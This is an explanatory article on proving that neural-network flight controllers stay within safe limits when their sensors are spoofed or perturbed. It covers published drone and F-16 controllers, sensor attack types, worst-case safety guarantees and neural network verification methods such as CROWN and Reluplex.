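# Proving that learned flight controllers stay safe when their sensors are attacked

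## Learned flight controllers and how their sensors can be deceived

A learned flight controller is a neural network that turns sensor readings into flight commands. Engineers train it rather than writing its rules by hand. The network has thousands of adjustable numbers, usually set by reinforcement learning, in which the network repeatedly flies a simulated aircraft and a training procedure adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behavior more likely. Such controllers have beaten champion drone-racing pilots and flown a modified F-16 fighter. Like other controllers, they act on measurements, so anyone who can falsify the measurements can influence the flight without touching the software. Researchers in control theory, computer security and formal verification (the mathematical proof of properties of programs) now study whether engineers can prove that the aircraft will stay within safe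 limits even when its measurements are falsified.

### The control loop

An aircraft's state consists of its position, velocity, attitude (which way it points and leans) and rate of rotation, and for a drone also the speed of each motor. No single sensor measures all of this. A satellite-navigation receiver gives position. Accelerometers and gyroscopes, packaged together as an inertial measurement unit, give acceleration and rotation rate. A camera gives images, which software can use to work out where known landmarks are. The state estimator combines these partial readings into one best guess of the state. Most aircraft use some form of Kalman filter, which predicts the next state from the last one and then corrects the prediction with each new measurement, giving more weight to measurements it treats as more certain.

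The estimate goes to the policy, the function that chooses a command. Actuators (motors, or the control surfaces of an aeroplane) carry out the command, the aircraft moves, and the sensors produce new readings. Aircraft, sensors and policy form a closed loop, in which each command changes the next reading. A false reading therefore affects later commands as well as the current one, because it moves the aircraft somewhere it would not otherwise have gone.

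A neural network can fill several roles in this loop. It may only help the estimator, by finding landmarks in camera images, while a conventional controller flies the aircraft. It may act as the policy but issue high-level commands, such as total thrust and desired rotation rates, which a conventional inner controller converts into motor signals. Or it may command the motors directly. The review *Vision Language Action (VLA) Models for Unmanned Aerial Robotics and Bimanual Manipulation* (2026) traces direct motor control to an early experiment in which a single network steadied a quadrotor (a four-propeller drone) thrown upside down at 5 m/s. *SkyDreamer* (2025) goes further and trains a racing policy end to end from vision.

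Pries and Ryll (2025), in *Learning Robust Agile Flight Control with Stability Guarantees*, combine a conventional controller that already stabilises the drone with a network that adds a correction. They restrict the network to a family of functions whose responses die away over time, so the correction cannot destabilise the combined system, provided that their model of the drone is accurate enough. Their proof covers bounded disturbances such as gusts, but it assumes that the controller reads the drone's true state, which an attack on the sensors prevents.

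### Controllers that have flown

Swift, a racing drone from the University of Zurich, is the usual starting point. In *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023), it won 15 of 25 races against three human champions. Its policy is a small network with two layers of 128 units and about 21,000 adjustable parameters. The network takes 31 input numbers that describe the drone's estimated state, the position of the next gate and the previous command. It outputs total thrust and three rotation rates, which an off-the-shelf inner controller turns into motor signals. One evaluation took 8 milliseconds on the onboard computer, which limits it to about 125 evaluations a second.

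Swift's training shows how much a policy depends on the quality of its sensor readings. Kaufmann and colleagues recorded about 50 seconds of real flight, compared the drone's own estimates with those of an external tracking system, and added a statistical model of the errors to the simulator. They also simulated three rival controllers, one of which had trained on randomly varied readings and physics to make it more robust. All three completed the track with perfect readings and idealised physics, but none finished a lap with realistic sensor errors or realistic aerodynamics. Swift did, but it had trained on errors modelled on those 50 seconds of flight, not on errors chosen to do harm.

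A drone from Delft University of Technology dropped the inner controller, so its policy commands each motor directly. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which won the Abu Dhabi autonomous racing competition in April 2025 and then beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament. The policy has 24 inputs, three layers of 64 units and four outputs, one for each motor, with roughly 10,000 adjustable numbers in total. It runs 500 times a second and can take a motor from zero to full power in 2 milliseconds. Its inputs come from a Kalman filter that combines inertial readings with gate positions, which a second neural network finds in 384-by-384-pixel images. Bahnam and colleagues concede that the policy "expects perfect state estimation".

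Human pilots have remained competitive with learned racers since then. In the final of the competition's second season, the South Korean pilot Minchan Kim narrowly beat the autonomous drone of the local team TII Racing in a best-of-nine series (Dajani, 2026, *Human edges AI in dramatic drone racing finale in Abu Dhabi*).

The main full-scale example is the X-62A, an F-16 rebuilt as a test aircraft. Software from the Air Combat Evolution programme of DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, first flew it in early December 2022, according to DARPA's *ACE Program’s AI Agents Transition from Simulation to Live Flight* (2023). DefenseScoop (2024) counts 21 test flights up to September 2023. By the end, the learned agents were fighting mock dogfights against a crewed F-16, with the two aircraft closing to within 2,000 feet at 1,200 miles per hour. Safety pilots on board could disengage the software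 but never had to during the dogfights, according to Kohler's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (2024). The announcement doesn't give network sizes or control rates.

That record contains little evidence about deception. *Training Environment for High Performance Reinforcement Learning* (2025), by an Air Force test pilot, points out that the X-62A does not integrate real-world sensors, contested environments or uncooperative adversaries. In a more recent campaign on the same aircraft, described in *Safety Guardrails in the Sky* (2026), Singletary, Cohen and colleagues tested software that overrides dangerous commands, but those commands came from a human pilot.

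### Small changes and false sensors

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered slightly to change a network's output a great deal. Researchers first described such inputs for image classifiers, where a change too faint for a person to notice could make the classifier mislabel an image. The effect arises because many small changes add up in the same direction. If a unit computes a weighted sum Σ wᵢxᵢ, an attacker who shifts every input by ε, up or down according to the sign of its weight, moves the sum by ε Σ|wᵢ|.

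Random noise has less effect than chosen changes of the same size, because its ups and downs mostly cancel. With n inputs of equal weight w, random shifts of size ε typically move the sum by about ε|w|√n, while chosen shifts move it by ε|w|n. The attacker's advantage is therefore a factor of √n, which is about 5 for the 24 inputs of the Delft policy and 384 for an image of 384 by 384 pixels with one number per pixel. A network that has coped with noise in training and tests may still fail against an attacker whose changes are no larger than that noise.

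Two kinds of attacker need separate treatment. The first can shift a reading by at most a stated amount ε, choosing a new shift at every step. This is called a bounded perturbation, and a controller can still use the reading because the true value lies within ε of it. The second can make a sensor report anything, and such a sensor is called a spoofed sensor. *Secure Safety Filter* (Tan, Sundar and colleagues, 2025) adopts this second model. A spoofed sensor carries no information on its own, so to stay safe the controller has to rely on the other sensors or on knowledge of how the aircraft moves.

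Where the bound applies also matters. Suppose an attacker can bias an accelerometer by only 0.1 m/s², about a hundredth of gravity. An estimator that calculates position from acceleration accumulates this error, so after t seconds the position is wrong by ½ × 0.1 × t² metres, which is 5 metres after ten seconds and 20 after twenty. A small bound on the sensor error therefore does not bound the error in the policy's input unless some other measurement keeps correcting the estimate.

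### Physical ways in

A satellite-navigation receiver computes its position from the arrival times of signals from several satellites. These signals are very faint at the ground, and most civilian ones carry no proof of origin. A nearby transmitter can broadcast slightly stronger counterfeits, wait for the receiver to lock on to them, and then change their timing so that the computed position drifts where the attacker chooses. The best-known alleged case is the American RQ-170 surveillance drone that came down in Iran in December 2011. Tan and colleagues write only that its GPS signal "was believed to be maliciously manipulated", and that belief rests on Iranian claims that nobody has independently confirmed. Better evidence comes from a June 2012 trial in New Mexico, in which Todd Humphreys and his students at the University of Texas at Austin sent counterfeit signals to a small unmanned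 helicopter. The helicopter's receiver reported a climb that was not happening, so the autopilot descended, and a safety pilot had to take over.

Accelerometers and gyroscopes infer motion from the movement of a tiny mass hung on springs inside the chip. Sound at the right pitch makes the mass resonate, and the chip registers motion that never took place. In 2015 a group at KAIST, a South Korean university, crashed a small drone this way. The loudspeaker was on the drone itself, so the test demonstrated the weakness more than a practical weapon. Both this drone and the Texas helicopter had conventional autopilots, so neither trial shows how a learned policy would have responded.

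An attacker can deceive a camera without touching the hardware by adding printed patterns to the scene, projecting light onto it or moving a landmark. A German group reported in 2023 that, in laboratory flights, a second small drone carrying printed patterns could lure a person-following drone away from the person it was following. Such attacks fit neither attacker model well, because they can change some pixels by any amount and leave the rest unchanged. Much of the mathematics assumes faint changes to every pixel, but these are hard to produce through a lens, and researchers have studied them mostly in simulation and on recorded images.

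Tan and colleagues also mention that compromised driver software or a compromised data bus lets an attacker rewrite readings after the sensor has produced them correctly. In their own tests, they emulated attacks at this level on a drone's position and velocity readings, first in simulation and then on the real machine, which behaved unsafely until they switched on their defence. The flights show what false readings do to a real aircraft, but not how hard it would be to cause them by radio or sound.

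Some of the most telling evidence that bad sensor data can cause crashes comes from flights with no attacker. The Delft drone's accelerometers could measure up to 16 g. Hard turns combined with vibration exceeded that limit, which made the accelerometers' output erratic and caused the position estimate to diverge. The controller that won the main event crashed on two of its seven flights for this reason. On the same drones, a badly placed camera cable picked up electrical interference, which corrupted between 8 and 75 percent of the images over ten flights and contributed to two more crashes.

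To fix the accelerometer problem, Bahnam and colleagues made the estimator discard any measured acceleration that differs from a physical model's prediction by more than 22 m/s² and use the prediction instead. This works well against sensor saturation, which it was designed to handle, but an attacker who knew the threshold could add a false 20 m/s² and stay under it. After 0.3 seconds of this without a camera fix, the estimated position would be off by 0.9 metres. The gates on the Abu Dhabi track were 1.5 metres wide.

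### Why testing cannot settle the matter

Aircraft are normally shown to be safe through testing, and the Delft team tested its networks extensively. They flew their most reliable network 43 times, with a success rate of 88.4 percent, and ran each network 100 times in simulation while randomly varying the drone's physical properties by up to 30 percent. The simulated lap times closely matched the real ones, but the crash rates matched less well because the simulator did not properly reproduce the errors of vision-based estimation. So even without an attack, the tests were weakest on vision-based estimation, the part of the control loop that an attacker would target.

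Random testing, even in a better simulator, cannot show that a policy is safe from sensor attacks. If a policy completes N test flights without failure, and those flights are drawn at random from the conditions it will meet, we can be 95 percent confident that its chance of failure per flight is below about 3/N. For three thousand flights, that bound is one in a thousand. The bound applies only to later flights drawn from the same distribution, and a flight under attack is not, because the attacker chooses the false readings. If one sequence of false readings in a trillion brings the aircraft down, random testing will almost certainly miss it, but an attacker with a copy of the network can compute it beforehand.

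Testing every case is also impossible. Even if an attacker could only make each of the Delft policy's 24 inputs ε too high or ε too low, there would be 2²⁴ combinations, nearly 17 million, for a single command. Two successive commands would allow about 280 trillion. The drone's winning run of 16.56 seconds involved more than 8,000 commands, and a real attacker could also use any value between the two extremes. Testers can search for bad sequences instead of drawing them at random, and they often find some, but a search that finds none doesn't rule out bad sequences among those it never tried.

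## Stating what the guarantee says

A proof can cover every sequence of false readings, which no test programme can do, but only for a particular model of the aircraft and the attacker, over a particular time span. The first step is therefore to write down exactly what the proof is meant to show.

### The claim in symbols

Let time pass in steps t = 0, 1, 2 and so on. At step t the aircraft is in state xₜ, the sensors produce a reading yₜ and the policy π turns that reading into a command uₜ. Three equations describe the closed loop:

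yₜ = h(xₜ, δₜ)

uₜ = π(yₜ)

xₜ₊₁ = f(xₜ, uₜ, wₜ)

Here f is a model of how the aircraft moves, h is a model of the sensors, wₜ is a disturbance such as wind, and δₜ is the attacker's falsification at that step. The guarantee is then:

for all x₀ in X₀, all w₀, w₁, … in W, all δ₀, δ₁, … in D, and all t ≤ T: xₜ is in S.

The guarantee is that the aircraft's state stays in the safe set S up to time T from any starting state in X₀, under any disturbances within W and any falsifications within D. *Robust Verification of Controllers under State Uncertainty via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Lin, Pinto and Bansal, 2025) uses the same claim in continuous time.

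The engineer fixes the policy before the attacker chooses what to send, so the claim covers an attacker who has a copy of the network and knows the coming wind. It also covers one who watches the aircraft and reacts, because whatever that attacker sends is one of the sequences in the "for all". A single bad sequence refutes the claim. Yang and Ozay call the search for such a sequence falsification, and a proof that none exists verification (*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections*, 2021).

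*Minimax dual control with finite-dimensional information state* (2023) traces worst-case control to Witsenhausen's 1966 doctoral thesis. Bertsekas and Rhodes (1971), in *On the Minimax Reachability of Target Sets and Target Tubes*, then posed nearly the problem above: how to keep the state inside a "tube", meaning a permitted set for each time step, under the worst combination of disturbances to the motion and the measurements. They assumed an adversary chooses the disturbances after the controller acts at each step. For exact measurements they found a necessary and sufficient condition for success, but for corrupted measurements they found only sufficient conditions. They were looking for a controller, whereas a team with a trained policy needs to check one it already has.

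### The one-axis drone

A drone that moves along a line is simple enough to settle by hand. Its state is its distance x from a target point, in metres. Ten times a second it receives a position reading and sets its velocity:

x⁺ = x + 0.1(u + w), with |w| ≤ 0.2

y = x + δ, with |δ| ≤ 0.3

u = −y

Here x⁺ is the position one step later, and 0.1 is the step length in seconds. The wind w can add up to 0.2 m/s in either direction, and the attacker can shift the reading by up to 0.3 m. The policy is a one-line rule standing in for a network. It steers the drone towards the target's apparent position, faster when the target appears farther away. The drone starts within 1 m of the target and must stay within 2 m.

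Putting the reading and the command into the first equation gives x⁺ = 0.9x + 0.1(w − δ). Since w − δ lies between −0.5 and 0.5, the largest possible deviation b obeys

b⁺ = 0.9b + 0.05.

Starting from b = 1, this gives 0.95, then 0.905, and 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.9ᵗ after t steps. The worst deviation is 0.67 m after one second and 0.56 m after two, and it tends to 0.5 m. It never exceeds 1 m, so the drone is safe for all time.

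These figures are exact because a drone that starts at 1 m passes through these positions if the attacker always subtracts 0.3 m from the reading while a steady wind blows outward at 0.2 m/s. At 0.5 m the reading is 0.2 m, so the drone flies back at 0.2 m/s and the wind cancels that motion.

According to the tutorial *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026), computing the exact reachable set (all the states the closed loop can reach) is generally intractable when the dynamics are nonlinear and the controller is a neural network. Verification tools therefore compute an over-approximation, a set that is certain to contain the exact one and is usually larger. If this larger set stays inside S, so does the aircraft. Such a method is sound, meaning that it never reports "safe" for a system that is unsafe in the model, but it may fail to confirm that a safe system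 is safe.

### What each choice costs

The safe set has to be defined in terms of the aircraft's true state, because a collision depends on its actual position, not its estimated one. *Output Feedback Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2026) defines safety this way for controllers that have access only to state estimates, and its definition includes a set of allowed starting estimates as well as a set of starting states. A more permissive safe set makes the proof easier but the result less useful. The guarantee also doesn't require the aircraft to reach a destination, so a drone that stays on the ground satisfies most versions of it.

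The aircraft model is always simpler than the aircraft. Lin and colleagues model an aeroplane that steers by camera as it taxis along a runway. Its state consists of its sideways position, distance along the runway and heading. Its speed is a constant 5 m/s, and it fails if it gets 10 m from the centreline. Engineers can widen W to make up for what a model omits. In *GUARDIAN*, Rober, Rose and How (2026) use the disturbance to cover outside forces, worn actuators and modelling errors together. Widening W also enlarges the reachable set. For the one-axis drone, each extra 0.1 m/s of disturbance adds 0.1 m to the final deviation. A slightly wider W will not make up for a fundamentally wrong assumption, such as that the one-axis drone can change velocity instantly, which no real drone can do.

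The attack set D is the choice most likely to mislead a reader. Rober and colleagues allow the attacker to change each number in the sensor's output by at most ε. Lin and colleagues instead bound the error in the position and heading that a network extracts from each image. They measured this error on simulated runway images and chose bounds that contained a given share of the measured errors. They proved that the aeroplane stays on the runway for 20 seconds when the bounds contained 99.68 percent of the errors, but the same controller was unsafe when the bounds contained 99.7 percent.

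The proof holds for every error within the bound, but some ordinary errors fall outside it. At ten images a second, a 20-second run would use 200 images, and an average of 0.6 of them would produce errors outside the bound even without an attacker. One such error wouldn't necessarily steer the aeroplane onto the grass, but the proof would no longer apply to that run. An attacker could also cause larger errors than those measured on unattacked images.

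D can also change with time. In a second study by Lin and colleagues, a rover drives in the dark, and the bound on its position error grows by 0.1 m for every second since it last switched on its headlights. A fixed bound large enough to cover the error at the end would be needlessly large at the start.

A short time limit T can make a true guarantee nearly worthless. Suppose the attacker can shift the one-axis drone's reading by 2.8 m instead of 0.3 m. The worst deviation b then follows b⁺ = 0.9b + 0.3, reaching 1.94 m after six steps and 2.04 m after seven. The drone is provably safe for 0.6 seconds, but 0.1 seconds later it can be outside the safe set. Lin and colleagues' rover calculations cover 5 seconds. A guarantee for all time usually requires an invariant set, a set of states that the closed loop never leaves once inside.

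The last choice is whether the guarantee holds with certainty or only with some probability. Dave, Venkatesh and Malikopoulos (2023), in *Approximate Information States for Worst-Case Control and Learning in Uncertain Systems*, explain that planning for the worst case gives a guarantee for each individual operation but worsens average performance. The worst case can be much larger than the typical deviation. If the one-axis drone's wind and reading errors are random, each spread evenly over its allowed range, the standard deviation of its position settles at about 0.05 m, a tenth of the worst case.

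There are intermediate versions. *Distributionally Robust Safety Verification of Neural Networks via Worst-Case CVaR* (2025) compares three for one small loop: a hard bound on the input, a bound that holds with a stated confidence, and a risk measure that averages over the worst part of the distribution. All probabilistic versions need a distribution, or at least a family of them, which is reasonable for wind. But an attacker chooses δ deliberately, so the guarantee must keep its "for all" over the false readings, however it treats the weather.

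### Steady commands and low average cost

Two other claims are often mistaken for this guarantee. The first is that a small change in the reading causes only a small change in the command: |π(y + δ) − π(y)| ≤ c for every allowed δ. This claim is about the network alone, and Everett (2021) notes in *Neural Network Verification in Control* that much of the work on verifying networks also studies the network in isolation.

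If the one-axis drone's policy is u = 0 whatever the reading, no attacker can alter its command, so c = 0, the best possible score. But a steady wind of 0.2 m/s would still push the drone from 1 m to beyond the 2 m limit in 51 steps, just over five seconds.

A policy can also fail this test badly and still be safe. Suppose the drone flies at 1 m/s in the negative direction whenever the reading is positive, and at 1 m/s in the positive direction otherwise. Near zero, a very small change in the reading can reverse the command. But once the drone is more than 0.3 m from the target, the attacker cannot hide which side it is on, and it moves back by at least 0.08 m per step even against the wind. From inside 0.3 m, one bad step can take it no farther than 0.42 m. Its long-run worst case is therefore 0.42 m, which is better than the smooth policy's 0.5 m, although this model allows instant reversals.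 Yang and Ozay give a more familiar example, in which an attack changes the command completely but does no harm because it only makes a vehicle pass an obstacle on the left instead of the right.

Bounds on the network are still useful as part of a safety proof, but Everett points out that in a closed loop any looseness in them compounds over time. Proving that the aircraft is safe also requires tracking how that looseness grows as the aircraft moves.

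The second claim is that the expected cost stays under a limit, where the cost might be 1 for a flight that leaves the safe set and 0 for any other. Constrained reinforcement learning aims for this by training a policy to score well while keeping the average cost low. One example policy commands u = −y when the reading is within 0.6 m of zero and u = +y otherwise. A network could learn this behavior if its training included almost no large readings. The drone starts at the target.

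This policy looks excellent when wind and reading errors are random, again spread evenly over their ranges. A reading can exceed 0.6 m only if the drone is more than 0.3 m out, which is over six standard deviations and happens on fewer than one step in 100 million. The expected cost of a ten-minute flight is below 0.0001.

An attacker who shifts each reading by no more than 0.3 m can bring the same drone down in 2.1 seconds. With the wind at 0.2 m/s in the positive direction, the attacker subtracts 0.3 m from every reading for nine steps, and the drone drifts to 0.31 m. The attacker then adds 0.3 m instead, which pushes the reading past 0.6 m. The policy steers the drone outward, and twelve steps later the drone is beyond 2 m.

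Dave and colleagues call expected cost an inadequate measure for applications that need a guarantee on each operation. They add that average performance degrades when the system meets a different distribution from the one assumed, as it does under attack. Running more simulations to estimate the average does not help either, as Lin and colleagues found with the rover. They simulated 10,000 runs with random errors from each starting state on a grid. The estimates settled within the first 1,000 runs, which would normally be a reason to stop, but they missed many states from which the worst-case calculation found a collision.

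### A limit that binds every controller

Some guarantees are out of reach for any policy. Take a system that drifts away from its target by itself:

x⁺ = 1.1x + 0.1u, with |u| ≤ 1, safe set |x| ≤ 1, and reading errors of up to 1.

With perfect readings the system is easy to control, since u = −x keeps x constant. But at x = 1 the next state is 1.1 + 0.1u, which is safe only if u ≤ −1, while at x = −1 safety requires u ≥ 1. With errors of up to 1, the attacker can make both states read as 0. Any command the controller sends when it receives 0 is therefore unsafe in at least one of the two states.

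Stronger motors would not help, because the two requirements would still conflict, but a more accurate sensor would. If the sensor error is at most 10/11, about 0.91, the controller u = −11y, limited to values between −1 and 1, keeps the system in the safe set from every starting state. No controller can do this if the error limit is even slightly higher.

Remembering earlier readings would not let a controller work out which side it is on. On the first step, it has no earlier readings. Even in an easier case, where the system starts at either 0.1 or −0.1, the attacker can report 0 at every step, which the rules allow as long as |x| ≤ 1. A controller with any amount of memory then receives the same history from both starting points and sends the same commands. Those commands shift both trajectories equally, while the gap between them grows by 10 percent a step. The gap starts at 0.2 and after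 25 steps exceeds 2, the width of the safe set, so at least one trajectory has left the set by then.

A controller that chooses commands at random still fails at least half the time from one of the two starting points, because any particular sequence of random choices leads to failure from at least one of them.

Memory helps when earlier readings contained information that the current one lacks. Yang and Ozay give a toy example with six states, where states 3 and 4 can look alike but need opposite commands, so every controller fails when the system starts in one of them. But state 1 leads to state 3 and state 2 leads to state 4, so if the system starts in 1 or 2, a controller that remembers which can later tell 3 from 4. Dave and colleagues explain that for worst-case problems of this kind, the controller can replace its entire memory with the set of states consistent with all past readings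 and commands. If two states in that set need incompatible commands, remembering more would not help the controller tell them apart.

The same limit applies to learned controllers, because the argument makes no assumption about how the controller computes its command, and training cannot recover information that the readings do not carry. Majumdar, Mei and Pacelli (2022), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Robot Control*, prove a similar limit for random noise. They derive an upper bound on the expected score from the amount of information a sensor gives about the state and the best score available without any sensor. The bound holds even for "a neural network with billions of parameters". Pacelli and Theodorou (2026), in *Fundamental Limits for Sensor-Based Control via the Gibbs Variational Principle*, derive a tighter limit, stated as a lower bound on the expected cost. On a test problem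 with a known optimum, their bound was more than 80 percent of the optimal cost at moderate noise. Both results concern averages, so a task may be impossible under attack even when these bounds allow good performance.

The one-axis drone avoids the limit because false readings can make two positions look the same only if they are at most 0.6 m apart, and the positions that need opposite commands, near 2 m and −2 m, are much farther apart. It loses this protection if its only sensor is spoofed. If the attacker reports 0 at every step, the controller cannot distinguish a drone that starts at 1 m with the wind blowing one way from one that starts at −1 m with the wind blowing the other way. The two drift apart by 0.04 m a step, so after 51 steps they cannot both be within 2 m of the target. No controller can guarantee more than five seconds of safety, and commanding u = 0 regardless of the readings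 already achieves that.

A theorem that guarantees safety under attack has to rule out this conflict in its assumptions. Rober and colleagues do so explicitly. Their method corrects commands during flight, and its guarantee requires that, near the edge of the safe set, one direction of command is safe for every state consistent with the sensor reading. It also requires the attack to be small enough that those states stay close together. Engineers can check the first condition before take-off. The second depends on how sensitive the network is to the current image, so the aircraft has to check it in flight.

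## Bounding the network's commands for a range of false readings

Any guarantee against false readings depends on which commands the attacker can make the policy issue. Under a bounded perturbation, the attacker can shift each number in the true reading y₀ by up to ε, so the network's input can be any point in a box around y₀. Most proofs first over-approximate the network's commands, which means finding limits that contain every command it could issue for inputs in that box.

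For a single weighted sum this is easy, since the worst shift changes the sum by ε Σ|wᵢ|. A network is harder because its units bend. Most work in this area concerns ReLU units (rectified linear units). Such a unit computes a weighted sum z of its inputs, plus a constant, and outputs z if z is positive and 0 otherwise. With two of them, the one-axis drone's rule u = −y becomes a small network:

u = ReLU(−y) − ReLU(y)

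At y = 0.5, the first unit outputs 0 and the second outputs 0.5, so the command is −0.5 m/s. The drone starts within 1 m of its target and the attacker can shift the reading by 0.3 m, so the reading y satisfies |y| ≤ 1.3.

### Intervals

Interval bound propagation requires the least computation, about as much as running the network twice. It replaces every number in the network with a lower and an upper limit and carries both through the layers. To find the upper limit of a weighted sum, it uses the upper limit of each input with a positive weight and the lower limit of each input with a negative weight. A ReLU unit then raises any negative limit to zero. In the example, −y and y both lie between −1.3 and 1.3, so each unit's output lies between 0 and 1.3, and |u| ≤ 1.3.

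Those limits happen to be exact, but they don't preserve the link between the command and the reading. For example, u + y is zero for every reading because the policy always commands the opposite of what it receives. Intervals only limit it to between −2.6 and 2.6, because they combine the largest command with the largest reading, which never occur together. Intervals overestimate in the same way at every layer of a deep network, and the excess usually grows with depth. Engineers use them where speed matters more than precision, such as in a training procedure that has to compute limits millions of times.

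### Linear bounds

CROWN, a method from 2018, keeps the link by bounding each unit with straight lines. Suppose that a unit's sum z lies between l and h. If l is at least 0, the unit always outputs z, and if h is at most 0, it always outputs 0. Neither case needs an approximation. If l is negative and h positive, the unit is called unstable, and CROWN uses

αz ≤ ReLU(z) ≤ h(z − l)/(h − l), for any α from 0 to 1.

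The upper line joins the two ends of the ReLU's graph. The lower line passes through the graph's corner at zero and stays on or below the graph for any slope from 0 to 1.

CROWN works backwards from the output. To find an upper limit on the command, it replaces each unit in the last hidden layer with its upper line if the unit's weight is positive and with its lower line if the weight is negative. This gives an expression in the units of the previous layer, and CROWN repeats the step until only the readings remain. The result is u ≤ Σ aᵢyᵢ + c, and the largest value of the right side over the box is Σ aᵢy₀ᵢ + c + ε Σ|aᵢ|. CROWN computes the limits l and h for the hidden units in the same way, one layer at a time, so the work grows roughly with the square of the number of layers.

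For the one-axis policy, l = −1.3 and h = 1.3, which makes the upper line 0.5z + 0.65. The first unit has a positive weight and contributes at most −0.5y + 0.65. The second has a negative weight and contributes at most −αy. Together they give

u ≤ −(0.5 + α)y + 0.65.

This is true for every α from 0 to 1, so the verifier is free to choose. The best choice depends on the question:

| Upper limit on | α = 0 | α = 0.5 | α = 1 | True maximum |
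|---|---|---|---|---|
| u, for any reading with \|y\| ≤ 1.3 | 1.3 | 1.95 | 2.6 | 1.3 |
| u, when y is at least 0.7 | 0.3 | −0.05 | −0.4 | −0.7 |
| u + y | 1.3 | 0.65 | 1.3 | 0 |

In the second row, the drone is 1 m out on the positive side and the attacker cannot push the reading below 0.7 m. With α = 0 the verifier cannot rule out a command that sends the drone farther out, but with α = 1 it proves that the drone heads back at at least 0.4 m/s. However, α = 1 is the worst choice for the first row. Plain CROWN picks each slope by a fixed rule that uses only l and h, so it can easily pick the wrong slope for the property being verified.

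### Tuning the slopes and splitting the problem

An improved version, α-CROWN, tunes the slopes by gradient ascent, adjusting them step by step to tighten the final limit. The tuning can stop at any time because every intermediate choice of slopes also gives a valid limit.

No choice of α gives a bound on u + y tighter than 0.65, although the true value is 0. Branch and bound tightens the bound by dividing the problem into parts, bounding each part separately, and dividing again wherever the result is still too loose. Here one division at y = 0 is enough. For readings above zero, the first unit always outputs 0 and the second always outputs y, so u = −y exactly. For readings below zero, the units swap roles, and u is again exactly −y.

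A verifier can divide either the box of readings or the states of the units. Dividing the box works well when there are few inputs. Halving the range of each of five inputs makes 32 smaller boxes, and the number doubles with each additional input. With many inputs, it usually works better to pick an unstable unit and treat "z is positive" and "z is negative" as two cases. In the worst case, k unstable units lead to 2ᵏ cases, but the verifier can drop a case as soon as the limit computed for it proves the property.

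Each such division gives the verifier a new fact, and the β in the verifier α,β-CROWN refers to a way of using it. Suppose the verifier has divided on the second unit and is working on the case y ≥ 0. Then ReLU(y) = y, so u + y = ReLU(−y) ≤ −0.5y + 0.65. Over the original box, the right-hand side reaches 1.3 at y = −1.3, a reading this case excludes. Since y ≥ 0, the verifier can add βy to the right-hand side for any β ≥ 0 and the inequality stays true. With β = 0.5, the y terms cancel and the limit falls to 0.65. Recomputing l and h for the first unit would lower it to 0.

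Some problems need much more splitting than others. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report the results of SuperSimple, a deliberately basic entry that searches for counterexamples and then applies CROWN and α-CROWN without splitting. It proved 120 of the 121 properties that the best tools proved on a set of malware classifiers, but only 54 of 139 on a set of aircraft collision-avoidance networks. An engineer would therefore try the bounds without splitting first and split only where they fail.

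### Exact solving and the ACAS Xu networks

Another approach hands the whole question to a general solver: is there a reading in the box that breaks the property? In integer programming, each unstable unit with sum z and output a gets a variable b that can only be 0 or 1, along with four constraints:

a ≥ 0, a ≥ z, a ≤ hb, a ≤ z − l(1 − b)

Setting b = 1 forces a = z, and b = 0 forces a = 0. If the solver temporarily lets b take fractional values, the constraints reduce to CROWN's upper line together with a ≥ 0 and a ≥ z. Tight limits l and h therefore help the exact solver too. Ladner and colleagues explain that α,β-CROWN switches to integer programming for some smaller networks, using limits from α-CROWN.

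Satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solvers combine case-by-case logic with arithmetic. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) adapted one to ReLU networks in *Reluplex*. According to their paper, earlier specialised tools could handle only very small networks, for example with a single hidden layer of 10 to 20 units. Reluplex gives each unit two variables, one for its summed input and one for its output, and temporarily allows them to violate the ReLU relation. It finds values that satisfy all the linear equations, repairs units that violate the relation, and splits a unit into its two cases only if repairs fail.

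Suppose we ask Reluplex to find a reading at which u + y is at least 0.1. It might start with y = 0 and the first unit's output at 0.1. These values satisfy the equations, but the unit should output 0 when y = 0. Changing y to −0.1 makes the unit's output correct but brings u + y back to 0, which is too small. Reluplex then splits the problem into two cases. If y ≤ 0, the units output −y and 0, so u + y = 0. If y ≥ 0, they output 0 and y, so u + y is again 0. Neither case reaches 0.1, so no such reading exists. Katz and colleagues use nearly the same network, with the sign reversed, as their running example.

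Their real test was ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, in an early prototype that used 45 neural networks. Each network has 300 ReLU units and about 13,000 parameters. Its five inputs describe the aircraft and a nearby intruder. Its five outputs score the possible advisories, which are "clear of conflict" and four turns, and the system chooses the advisory with the lowest score. One property required that the network always advise "clear of conflict" when the intruder is far enough away. Another required that it never do so when the intruder is close and on a collision course. A third kind required that small changes to certain inputs leave the advisory unchanged.

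Katz and colleagues also proved that verifying even simple properties of ReLU networks is NP-complete. A proposed counterexample is easy to check by running the network. But a method that could quickly decide every such question would also quickly solve many other problems for which nobody knows a fast method. The proof works by turning logic puzzles into networks. Write 1 for true and 0 for false, and consider the condition "A or B or not C". The unit ReLU(c − a − b) outputs 1 if the condition fails and 0 if it holds. For an input a between 0 and 1, a − ReLU(2a − 1) is zero only when a is exactly 0 or 1, which rules out the values in between. A network built from these pieces can output all zeros only if the puzzle has a solution.

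The result concerns the hardest cases, and practical ones can be much easier. VNN-COMP includes 100 networks that encode puzzles of this kind, with up to 100 variables, and four tools solved them all. Checking ACAS Xu has also become much faster. The benchmark has ten properties, four checked on all 45 networks and six on one network each, for a total of 186 checks. The original checks took from seconds to days, and some never finished. In 2026 three tools completed all 186 within a limit of 116 seconds per check, proving 139 and finding counterexamples to 47. α,β-CROWN took less than 2.5 seconds on each of the first ten checks. Part of the gain comes from graphics processors, and SuperSimple's 54 proofs suggest that branch and bound accounts for much of the rest.

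### What current verifiers can handle

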